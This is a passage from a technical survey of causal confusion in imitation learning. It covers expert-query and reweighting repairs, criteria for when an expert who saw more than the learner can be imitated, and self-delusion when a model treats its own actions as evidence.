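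The right repair may also depend on the type of policy. The earlier repairs were for regression policies, which tended to repeat themselves too much. Past-token prediction trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions, but it doesn't directly reward repeating them, because the policy's future actions still have to match the expert's. Even so, it would be sensible to measure the action predictability ratio before choosing between the two kinds of repair. Past actions are also an incomplete memory, as the later comparison with BPP showed in a task where the robot had to search drawers. Long histories slow the policy down, so Torne and colleagues skip some past frames and let the robot carry out more actions between observations, which makes it slower to react.

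### Comparing the repairs

The results below come from different tasks and base models, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows. But Chuang and colleagues compared the adversary, keyframe reweighting and residual prediction directly, and residual prediction did best on NoCrash.

| Repair | What the engineer must know | Example result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | The cue is in the history | NoCrash success with a speedometer: 33.0% → 42.7% | Hides movement; 25.7% → 9.2% without a speedometer |
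| Target-conditioned adversary | The cue is the previous action | Hopper reward: 293 → 1,086 | Often worse than plain cloning on images |
| Keyframe reweighting | The cue is the previous action | NoCrash success without a speedometer: 25.7% → 36.8% | May emphasise the demonstrator's mistakes |
| Residual prediction | The cue is the previous action | NoCrash success without a speedometer: 34.1% → 52.0% | May keep some of the cue |
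| Random object masking | The cue is a visible object | Average Atari score: 73.2% → 105.6% of human level | Hides causes as well as cues; smaller gains in a later test |
| Gaze | Where the expert looked | Atari with the previous action on screen: 27.1% better than cloning | Needs an eye tracker; not meant for copycat behaviour |
| Learned input masks | Nothing about the cue | Cube passing without distractors: 23% → 82% | Needs trial runs and a reward |
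| Subtracting typical contexts | Nothing about the cue | Bench2Drive success: 14.2% → 19.4% | The clusters may not match the real confounders |
| Past-token prediction | The policy uses its history too little | Four real robot tasks: 70%, against 15% without history | Slower reactions; past actions may not show progress |

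## Repairing a policy by running it or asking the expert

If an engineer can run the clone, or the expert will answer more questions, they can collect the situations that the recording lacks. The best-known way to do this is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the paper that compares T²ε with Tε. It works in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
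2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new clone and go back to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps whichever clone scores best in validation.

On a test track, the clone that brakes when the dashboard light is on might approach a dummy pedestrian with the light off for 30 frames, and the expert would label all 30 "brake". After 20 such approaches, the data would contain 650 frames with a pedestrian and no light, up from 50. The light-following rule would then be wrong in 700 of 10,600 frames, so its accuracy would drop from 99% to 93%. Nobody has to know that the light is the problem, because whatever cue a clone relies on, its mistakes take it to situations where the cue is wrong, and the expert labels those.

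Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds (roughly proportional to T), at least one of the clones makes only about Tε mistakes. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations that all the clones reached. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the harm of the worst one. In a task where one mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T, so DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that such bounds don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

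The main drawback is the demand on the expert's time. When the previous action was among the inputs, de Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Labelling is also awkward, because a person has to say how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) says that experts struggle to correct a robot partly because it starts to oscillate when control switches back and forth between the person and the policy. Repairing a policy this way also means letting it drive while it is still faulty.

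Later versions reduce these problems. HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control. ThriftyDAgger has the robot request help when several copies of the policy output conflicting actions or when it estimates that it will probably fail. Methods based on human takeovers tend to work well, but according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, a long takeover can carry the robot far from the situations its own policy would reach, which are the ones that need labels.

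### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues argue that far fewer labels are enough if the only thing to find out is which inputs are causes. Their method first trains one network with random masks over its n inputs, much as Causal-ACT does with image features. For a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, the network computes

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its entry in the mask G, so a zero entry hides the input. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. Training in effect gives the network 2ⁿ policies, one for each mask. The second stage searches for the policy that uses the pedestrian as an input but not the light.

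If the task has a measurable reward, the search uses trial runs to fit a linear model of how much each input adds to the reward, similar to Causal-ACT's search. After every episode, it updates the model and draws the next mask of inputs at random, favouring inputs that have been associated with high rewards so far. The final policy uses the inputs with positive weights. Pong had 30 inputs and so over a billion possible masks, but the linear model needs only one weight per input.

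The other version of the search asks the expert for labels. It runs a mixture of the masked policies, picks the situations where they disagree most, and has the expert label only those. For example, when a pedestrian is in view and the light is off, a policy that uses only the light drives on, while one that uses only the pedestrian brakes. A single label there is evidence against many masks, whereas a label on an empty road with the light off would be nearly useless. The search then scores each mask by how well its policy agrees with the expert's labels.

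In MountainCar and Hopper, searching by reward selected the correct inputs. After tens of episodes, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as a clone that had never received the previous action. In Hopper, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until its runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. GAIL performed about equally well with and without the previous action, so causal confusion doesn't seem to affect it. We would expect this from the coverage argument, since GAIL trains in situations that it reaches itself.

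Expert queries did less well than searching by reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, they beat DAgger with the same number of labels but closed only part of the gap. They were ineffective on the Atari games, though searching by reward helped in all three. De Haan and colleagues think the queries failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. For example, a Pong player could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

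A mask is useful only if each input stands for one thing. De Haan and colleagues therefore compressed each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to keep separate factors in separate numbers. The compression lowered the reward somewhat. To measure how much the separation matters, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, so that no mask could remove the previous action alone. With mixed inputs, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of searching by reward, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. Separating the factors in a real street scene is much harder than in Pong, and they acknowledge that they validated the method only in simplified settings.

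### Using a simulator in place of new labels

Spencer and colleagues designed ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) for their Goldilocks regime, where the recording covers every situation the clone will meet, but some of them in too few frames. ALICE gives those frames more weight and uses a simulator to find them. In each round, it runs the current clone in the simulator and estimates a ratio for every recorded situation s:

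r(s) = how often the clone visits s / how often the expert visits s

It then retrains the clone with each frame weighted by r(s). The new clone visits different situations, so the method estimates the ratios again and repeats the process until the policy converges.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian was in view with the light off in 0.5% of the recorded frames and 10% of the frames from the clone's own driving. Each of those 50 recorded frames now counts 20 times, so together they make up 10% of the total weight. The light-following rule gets all of them wrong, so its weighted accuracy is at most 90%. Keyframe reweighting has a similar aim, but it infers which frames matter from changes in the expert's actions, while ALICE measures which states the clone visits.

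The resulting policy makes at most T(ε + γ) mistakes, where ε is its weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. This holds only if the recording has that coverage.

A second version doesn't need that condition. It trains the policy so that the situations its actions lead to match those that followed the expert's actions. Its guarantee instead requires that the policy can always return to expert-like situations in one step, which a car that has skidded into a ditch can't do. Spencer and colleagues call this "often a very strong requirement".

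Both guarantees for ALICE are theoretical. Spencer and colleagues report no case in which it beat plain cloning, but cloning left little room for improvement on most of the standard tasks. They call for harder benchmarks in the Goldilocks regime.

### Choosing what to train on in a fixed log

Someone doing offline reinforcement learning may have neither a simulator nor an expert. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) changed only how often the learner trains on each step in the log. They suspected that the log usually contains steps that expose a spurious cue, but that ordinary training samples them too rarely.

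Their learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. It is conservative, meaning it keeps the estimates low for actions that are rare in the log. Gupta and colleagues trained several networks in parallel to make these estimates. For each logged step, every network also estimates the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than that network's average action in the same situation. Steps on which the advantage estimates disagree come up more often in training. A second version favours steps where the networks' reward predictions are furthest off.

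| Task | Spurious cue | Result of active sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-World, a small grid with a traffic light | A tile that turns yellow when the vehicle ahead stops; following it is right for 98% of the data | Learned about as fast as without the tile; uniform sampling took four times as many steps |
| Maze | The goal is at the top right in 6,000 episodes and in a random place in 200 | Same final reward as uniform sampling, in half the steps |
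| Enduro | The previous action, drawn on the screen | About 40% more reward than uniform sampling |

In Enduro, active sampling with 70% of the data also beat uniform sampling with all of it. Collecting more of the same data would therefore not have been worth the effort, just as it wasn't for Codevilla and colleagues' cars.

Uniform sampling eventually succeeded in the first two tasks, which supports the view that some causal confusion is slow optimisation. The Enduro result comes from a favourable case, though. Gupta and colleagues drew the previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games, saw confusion in only a few, and chose Enduro because the effect there was consistent. Perhaps a learner that receives rewards is less prone to copying past actions than one trained only to predict actions. Sampling also can't help if the cue and the cause always match in the logged data.

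### When the policy's own runs create the cue

A learner that chooses its own actions can still become confused. Schulte and Poupart argue that nothing hidden from such a learner can have influenced its actions, but what it observes may still include spurious cues. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that many algorithms, including some proven to eventually act almost optimally, pick up such cues when they explore too little. They propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on the environment, and report that it avoids confusion better than earlier methods on a range of tasks.

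In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain how a policy can produce a spurious cue by itself. In one of their mazes, the learner sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals the colour, and it can forget the signal. If a patch of ice then pushes it onto the other path, it goes to the wrong goal. Being on the green path predicts a green signal, but an intervention that puts the learner there, do(green path), has no effect on the signal.

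Suau and colleagues trained PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's runs. Its performance on the icy maze improved at first, then got worse as the policy settled on particular paths. DQN, which also learns from stored runs of its earlier policies, handled the ice when it stored the last 100,000 steps. With only the last 10,000, it got worse too, unless it took a random action 10% of the time. These are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to keep all the earlier data in step 4 of DAgger, since a clone trained only on the latest round could lose what it learned from previous ones.

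### Corrections that relearn the whole task

Retraining a large robot model after every round of corrections is slow. Guo and colleagues instead keep the base policy fixed and train a small network, the residual head, whose output Δ they add to the base policy's action. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the head learns the difference between the person's action and the base policy's, a_human − a_base.

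It seems natural to give the head the base policy's action as an input, so that it has something to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. The head's error on a training example is

Δ − (a_human − a_base) = (a_base + Δ) − a_human

The right-hand side is the error of a complete policy, a_base + Δ, that tries to clone the person. If the head receives a_base, it can subtract a_base and substitute any other action. Training the head is then equivalent to training a new clone from scratch, so a small network has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers, in situations where a much larger model has failed. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion because the person was reacting to the scene, not to the base policy's action, which they had overridden.

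The experiments are more important than the theorem, because the theorem lets the head be any function. The base policy computes its action, a_base, from the camera images and the robot's position, which the head also receives. For a given instruction, an unlimited head could therefore work out a_base and cancel it even without receiving a_base as an input. In practice, a small network can easily copy a number from its input but can't reproduce the output of a huge model, which is presumably why removing the input helps.

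In the repaired version, the head receives the images, the robot's position, the time and the length, but not the direction, of the step the base policy intended. The training target keeps that length because people move slowly when they steer a robot close to its goal, and the robot should learn their path but not their speed. The head trains after each takeover, so the operator can see the robot improve during the same session.

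Guo and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten attempts per plug:

| Method | Human time | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 5 hours of demonstrations | 10.0% |
| π0.5 retrained with HG-DAgger | 2 more hours | 20.0% |
| π0.5 with the repaired residual head | 2 more hours | 53.3% |
| HIL-SERL, reinforcement learning with human help | 2 hours | 3.3% |

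The residual head succeeded 16 times out of 30 and HG-DAgger 6 times. But the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the base policy's action.

A simulated task in which a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target isolates the effect of giving the correction head the base policy's action. The base policy, π0.5, succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the repaired head, which doesn't receive that action. When the head did receive it, success fell to 40.0%, below π0.5 alone. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. The pad's average overlap with the target was still higher with this head (50.9%) than with π0.5 alone (39.3%).

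A residual head doesn't help a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which outputs an occasional target position instead of a stream of movements. Guo and colleagues put the correction into the prompt, as a note of where the person took over and where they handed back control. The same kind of failure had often largely stopped after two or three takeovers. In a simulated task of attaching a camera to a tripod, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 0% to 50%. This method can't teach fine movements that need continuous correction, because each takeover gives the model only two positions to learn from.

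## Checking whether an expert who saw more than the learner can be imitated

The fixes so far assume that the learner's inputs contain whatever the expert was reacting to. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study a case where this assumption fails. Drones film cars on a highway, and a policy learns from the footage when to accelerate. The footage shows every car's speed and position, but not the tail lights that the human drivers were watching.

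Zhang and colleagues use a small model to show how much this can matter. Z stands for the speeds and positions, L for the tail light, X for the driver's action and Y for the reward, which the drones don't record either. Each is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Z and U are independent coin flips, and the rest follows from them:

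L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ ¬L, Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

| Z | L | Driver's action | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally common, and the driver earns 1 in all of them. A learner that can't see L sees the driver choose action 1 half the time, whether Z is 0 or 1. P(X = 1 | Z) is therefore 0.5, and a perfect clone chooses each action with equal probability. It picks the right action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. More footage won't help, because the clone already has the exact probabilities. No other rule based on Z does better, since Z doesn't indicate whether the two columns match.

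This is a worst case. On a real highway, speeds and distances would partly reveal whether the car in front is braking, so a clone would probably lose less.

### Matching a reward without knowing it

The expert's reward is imitable, given a causal diagram, if the learner can compute a policy π from the record that satisfies

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. Here do(π) means letting π choose the actions, so the clone's rewards must have the same distribution as the expert's. The definition doesn't require the expert to be any good. And if a reward is not imitable, this only means that no policy comes with a guarantee. A clone might still do well in the world as it happens to be.

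A policy's value is identifiable if it can be calculated from the record and the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that imitability and identifiability can each hold without the other, and a shop can illustrate both cases. The shopkeeper orders either umbrellas or sunglasses every day, and the supplier sends the wrong item 10% of the time. The weather is wet half the time, and the day is a success if the delivery suits the weather.

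Suppose first that the shopkeeper orders by habit, without a forecast, and nobody logs the successes. A clone that orders umbrellas equally often will succeed equally often, so the reward is imitable, but nobody can calculate it from the log.

Now suppose that the shopkeeper has a perfect forecast, and that the log omits it but does record successes. The shopkeeper succeeds 90% of the time, while every ordering policy that doesn't use the forecast succeeds 50% of the time. One can calculate that 50% from the log, because the order affects success only through the recorded delivery. The value of every such policy is therefore identifiable, but no such policy matches the shopkeeper's success rate.

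### Looking for open paths

Zhang and colleagues decide whether a reward is imitable by looking for paths in the causal diagram. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It can carry a correlation from one end to the other only if it is open rather than blocked.

Using a variable as an input usually blocks the paths that run through it. If pedestrians cause both braking and honking, the two are correlated, but not once you know whether a pedestrian is there. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet (→ C ←). A collider blocks the path until you use it as an input, which opens the path. For example, fire and steam can both set off an alarm. They may be unrelated in general, but if the alarm is ringing and there is no steam, there is probably a fire. Using a variable that the collider influences as an input can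 also open the path.

A set of inputs meets the π-backdoor criterion if:

1. the learner can observe all of them before acting, and
2. they block every path between the action and the reward, after one deletes the arrows that leave the action.

The deleted arrows represent the action's effects, which are the same whether the expert or the clone acts. If a path is still open, the expert's action was correlated with the reward for some other reason, such as the expert's knowledge of the tail light, that may not apply to a clone. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The imitating policy is then P(x | z), which is ordinary behavioural cloning with z as the input.

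In the highway diagram, Z and the tail light L both have arrows to the action and the reward, and Z has an arrow to L. Using Z as an input blocks every path through Z. But the path action ← L → reward stays open, and only L could block it. The learner can't see L, so the reward isn't imitable.

Removing the arrow from the tail light to the reward makes the reward imitable, because all the remaining paths run through Z. The clone still can't detect when the light is on, but this no longer matters, because the reward depends only on the clone's action, the speeds and the positions. The assumption that the light has no direct effect on the reward would be hard to defend on a real road, where a tail light gives warning before the car's speed has changed much.

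A missing input can also be harmless when the learner can reconstruct it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. In the paper's model, the traffic ahead, behind and to the side determines whether a horn sounds. With cameras on all sides, the learner can work out when the driver would have heard a horn, and it earns the same reward as the driver, 1. Without the side cameras, no policy earns more than 0.5.

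### Inputs that make imitation worse

Because of colliders, a clone can do worse with an extra input even if the input is accurate and the data are unlimited. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a modified version of the highway example, partly based on real drone recordings. The record now includes whether a car on the left is braking. Its driver reacts to the same tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. This creates a path on which the left car's braking is a collider:

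action ← tail light → left car's braking ← weather → reward

A clone that ignored the left car matched the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. A clone that used every available input had a difference of 0.2937.

Leaving out everything the expert didn't use isn't a safe rule either. An input that the expert ignored may lie on an open path and be the only recorded variable that can block it. Kumor and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a clone's inputs, on four diagrams with two actions each. For each diagram they drew 10,000 random models and measured the average gap between the expert's mean reward and the clone's:

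| What is special about the diagram | All observed inputs | Only inputs the expert used | Chosen from the diagram, one action at a time | Chosen from the diagram, all actions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input opens a path | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| The clone needs an input the expert didn't use | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| The second action can make up for the first | 0.26% | 0.27% | No policy offered | 0.04% |
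| Not imitable | 0.19% | 0.19% | No policy offered | No policy offered |

Gaps of about 0.04% or 0.05% are sampling noise. The larger gaps are still only a fraction of one per cent, though they varied a lot between models. The exclusive-or examples show how much damage the wrong inputs can do, but these results suggest that the damage is usually much smaller in a model drawn at random. It may be larger in real tasks, which aren't drawn at random, because an expert who looks at a tail light probably has a reason to.

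### Several actions in a row

The third row of the table concerns a problem that arises only when the learner acts more than once. Statisticians already had a backdoor test for sequences of actions, but Kumor and colleagues found that it approves some tasks in which imitation fails. In their example, U₁ and U₂ are hidden coin flips:

1. The expert's first action is X₁ = U₁.
2. Everyone then sees Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂.
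3. The expert's second action is X₂ = Z.
4. The reward is 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, and 0 otherwise.

The expert always earns 1, because U₁ ⊕ (U₁ ⊕ U₂) = U₂. A learner can copy the second action perfectly but has to guess the first, so it earns 0.5 on average. The older test misses this failure because it checks the first action as if someone had set the second from outside, when the clone's second action actually depends on Z, which depends on U₁.

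The sequential π-backdoor criterion checks the actions from last to first. It checks each action in a diagram redrawn so that all later actions depend on the clone's inputs instead of the expert's. The action passes if its own inputs block every path to the reward, as before, or if it no longer affects the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that the expert's reward is imitable exactly when every action can pass. They also give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs without trying every combination.

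A wrong action does no harm if later actions remove its effect on the reward. Suppose a driver hears a traffic report, uses it to choose a lane, and later takes the exit that goes with that lane. The learner can't hear the report, so it may choose the wrong lane. But if it then passes a sign with the same information, it can use the sign to choose the exit and ignore which lane it chose. If only the exit and the traffic affect the reward, the learner will do as well as the driver.

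### Using more than the diagram

If the criterion fails, the numbers in the record may still allow a match, which Zhang and colleagues call practical imitability. In one of their examples, the log is enough to calculate that action 0 earns 0.82 on average and action 1 earns 0.18. The expert takes action 0 in 82% of cases and also earns 0.82, thanks to hidden information about when to switch. A clone that copies the expert's frequencies does worse:

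0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70

But a policy that always takes action 0 earns 0.82 and matches the expert. More generally, the learner can match the expert's average by mixing actions in the right proportion, provided that average lies between the values of the worst and best actions. This condition fails for the shopkeeper with the forecast, who earns 90% when both orders are worth 50%.

If nobody recorded the reward, the learner can sometimes imitate the expert by matching a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's effect on the reward. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random models with a suitable diagram, and the expert could be imitated this way in about half of them.

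It can also help to know that some arrows in the causal graph matter only in certain situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a record of an expert's driving that omits the speed limit. A clone trained on it would drive at an average of the expert's speeds, which might be too fast on a winding road. But in heavy traffic nobody can drive fast enough for the limit to matter, so the clone can match the expert there.

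To guarantee a match overall, the reward must be imitable in every context. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large diagrams. The original criterion needs only one check, using all the available inputs that directly or indirectly influence the action or the reward. But their method can succeed where the original criterion fails. In one such simulated task, the expert's average reward was 1.367, compared with 1.358 for their method and about 1.19 for two simple clones.

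### Longer tasks

These examples have one or two actions, while a robot may take thousands. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested the approach on simulated robots that walk through mazes. In two of the mazes, the robot is a four-legged "ant" that a hidden wind pushes. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading is a collider, because the ant's orientation and the wind both influence it.

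Their simpler example shows why such a compass is dangerous. A robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed route, which succeeds only when there is no wind. During training the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The compass shows which route the robot is facing, but wind reverses the reading.

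| Policy | Wind 25% of the time | Wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without the compass, copying the expert's frequencies | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone that follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

Following the compass is the best way to predict the expert's action, but in windy weather it usually sends the robot down the exposed route. The training data contain every combination of inputs, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain this failure. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some situations more weight can't fix it, because the compass is the best predictor in all of them.

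In the mazes, they used the sequential criterion to choose the inputs, which excluded the compass. The full calculation took over four hours for an episode of 2,000 steps, and the number of inputs grew with every step. They therefore solved the problem for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reused the answer as a sliding window over the last k steps, which took seconds. They prove that this is correct if the diagram has the same structure at every step and no influence, including chains of hidden confounders, reaches back more than k steps. A hidden goal that lasted for the whole episode would break the second condition.

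Even with the right inputs, small errors can add up over a long task. Causal cloning, which is behavioural cloning with these inputs, reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% in the large maze, which takes about 700 steps, and 30.8% with a humanoid robot that needed about 1,000 or more. The humanoid also has 21 joints to control, compared with the ant's 8, so task length may not explain the whole drop.

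Tagor and colleagues turned to causal inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains a policy to earn it. The causal version does this using only inputs that the criterion allows. An earlier method of this kind, Causal GAIL, adapts the GAIL method that de Haan and colleagues used for comparison, but it rarely got far enough through a long maze to learn the end. The two new methods also learn from stored runs. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the policy's own. Causal IQ-Learn estimates action values that imply a reward consistent with the expert's choices. These are the success rates:

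| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Cloning with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Averaged over the four mazes, the new methods' success rates are about 90% of the expert's, but that average mostly reflects the ant mazes. In the medium humanoid maze, Causal SQIL reached 73% of the expert's rate and Causal IQ-Learn 57%. In the last maze even the expert nearly always failed, so the comparison there means little. The new methods also need up to two million steps of practice in the simulator, while causal cloning needs only the recordings.

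The zeros in the last column come from a harder test than the original theory describes, because Tagor and colleagues changed the wind between training and testing. When the wind stayed the same, the inverse methods did about as well with the compass as without it, so even a closed-loop test under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem. Leaving the compass out can also lower the success rate. When the wind disturbed the compass only slightly, GAIL succeeded in the medium ant maze 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it.

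Strictly speaking, the mazes aren't imitable, because the ant's hidden orientation affects where it goes. The criterion served as a guide to which inputs to avoid, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the good results.

### When the diagram is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must supply the diagram. Kumor and colleagues reply that any learner facing hidden variables needs some knowledge from outside the data. That seems right, but such knowledge can still be hard to get.

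In the highway example, an engineer who forgets the arrow from the tail light to the reward will wrongly conclude that the reward is imitable and train a clone on speeds and positions. In the exclusive-or model, that clone earns 0.5 instead of the 1 the engineer expected. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the footage, because it contains neither the tail light nor the reward and would look the same with or without the arrow.

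Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that an arrow missing from the diagram can lead to the wrong inputs, but they don't test a wrong diagram. Their compass results give some idea of how much harm such a mistake could do. An engineer who didn't know that wind disturbs the compass would have no reason to leave the compass out, and the ants that used it never reached the goal once the wind had changed.

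Drawing too many arrows is safer than drawing too few. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, so a policy's guarantee under the larger diagram still holds if some of those influences turn out not to exist. But with more arrows, the reward will more often be classified as not imitable under the criterion. On a real road, where almost anything might affect both the driver and the outcome, a cautious engineer may get that result nearly every time.

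Other methods don't need a full diagram but make different assumptions. Some use instruments, which are recorded variables that affect the expert's action but have no other connection to the outcome. These methods often assume that hidden disturbances last only a short time. Others try to infer the hidden variable during the episode.

The simplest solution may be to record what the learner is missing. Before buying a sensor, an engineer can add it to the diagram and repeat the check. In the car horn example, this would show that side cameras are enough without a microphone.

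## Inferring hidden context without treating one's own actions as evidence

A learner that lacks information the expert had can sometimes infer it while acting. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) describes drivers who slow down because the weather forecast mentioned ice. A self-driving car trained on their recordings doesn't get the forecast, but a policy with a memory could infer the ice from how the car slides. It could also use the car's speed. In the recordings, people drove fast only when there was no ice, so a policy that happens to be driving fast may treat its own speed as evidence that the road is free of ice.

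In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it self-delusion when a model takes its own actions as evidence about the world. The result often looks like copycat behaviour, but here the expert's past actions do contain information that the learner's own actions lack, because the expert knew the hidden fact.

### The prize and the frog

The smallest example in *Shaking the foundations* has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

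The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now let the model choose a box by sampling from its own prediction of the expert. It picks box 1 or box 2 at random, and then the same calculation makes it certain of a prize, although it will find a frog half the time. Compare the two probabilities for box 1:

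P(prize | box 1 opened) = P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) × 1 + P(prize in 2 | box 1 opened) × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in 1) × 1 + P(prize in 2) × 0 = 1/2

The intervention cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice of box, so opening box 1 is no longer evidence of where the prize is. If the model could observe the location, the two calculations would agree, because the choice would add no information about it.

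False certainty does no harm in this game, since the box is already open. It matters when the model has to choose again.

### Which factor the intervention removes

Ortega and colleagues' longer example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The learner has to find the best arm, θ, from its own pulls, a, and their results, o. These are the two ways to update its beliefs after one pull:

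Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

(The symbol ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total over all five arms.) The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have pulled this arm. The calculation should include that factor when the expert pulled the arm, but not when the learner did.

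Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing:

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "arm 3 is best" | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Weight of each other arm | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Probability that arm 3 is best | 0.03 / 0.09 = 33% | 0.05 / 0.65 = 8% |

Conditioning on the pull raises arm 3's probability above its initial 20%, even though the pull failed. The failure divides arm 3's odds relative to any other arm by 3, but treating the pull itself as evidence multiplies them by 6. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds, so an arm that never paid out would look better every time it was pulled.

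Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each rule. With conditioning, the learner settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With intervening, it tried several arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

The corrected rule amounts to Thompson sampling, an old method for problems like this one. The learner draws one hypothesis about θ at random, according to its current probability, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over the draws, this gives

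P(next action) = Σ_θ P(next action | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), past results)

which is exactly the prediction of the expert's next action with past actions treated as interventions. Under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy. It isn't necessarily the fastest way to find the best arm, as Vuorio and colleagues point out, because that may require deliberate exploration.

How much harm conditioning does depends on the two factors. If the feedback were reliable enough for a failure to divide the odds by 9, a failed pull would count against the arm after all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in a similar five-armed problem in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They found sharp boundaries between settings where the conditioning learner eventually did as well as the expert and settings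 where it could pick an arm at random and repeat it indefinitely, and be right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 pulls. The intervening learner matched the expert wherever the feedback was at all informative. An expert who made more mistakes was safer to clone, because each action revealed less about what the expert knew.

### Asking for a high score

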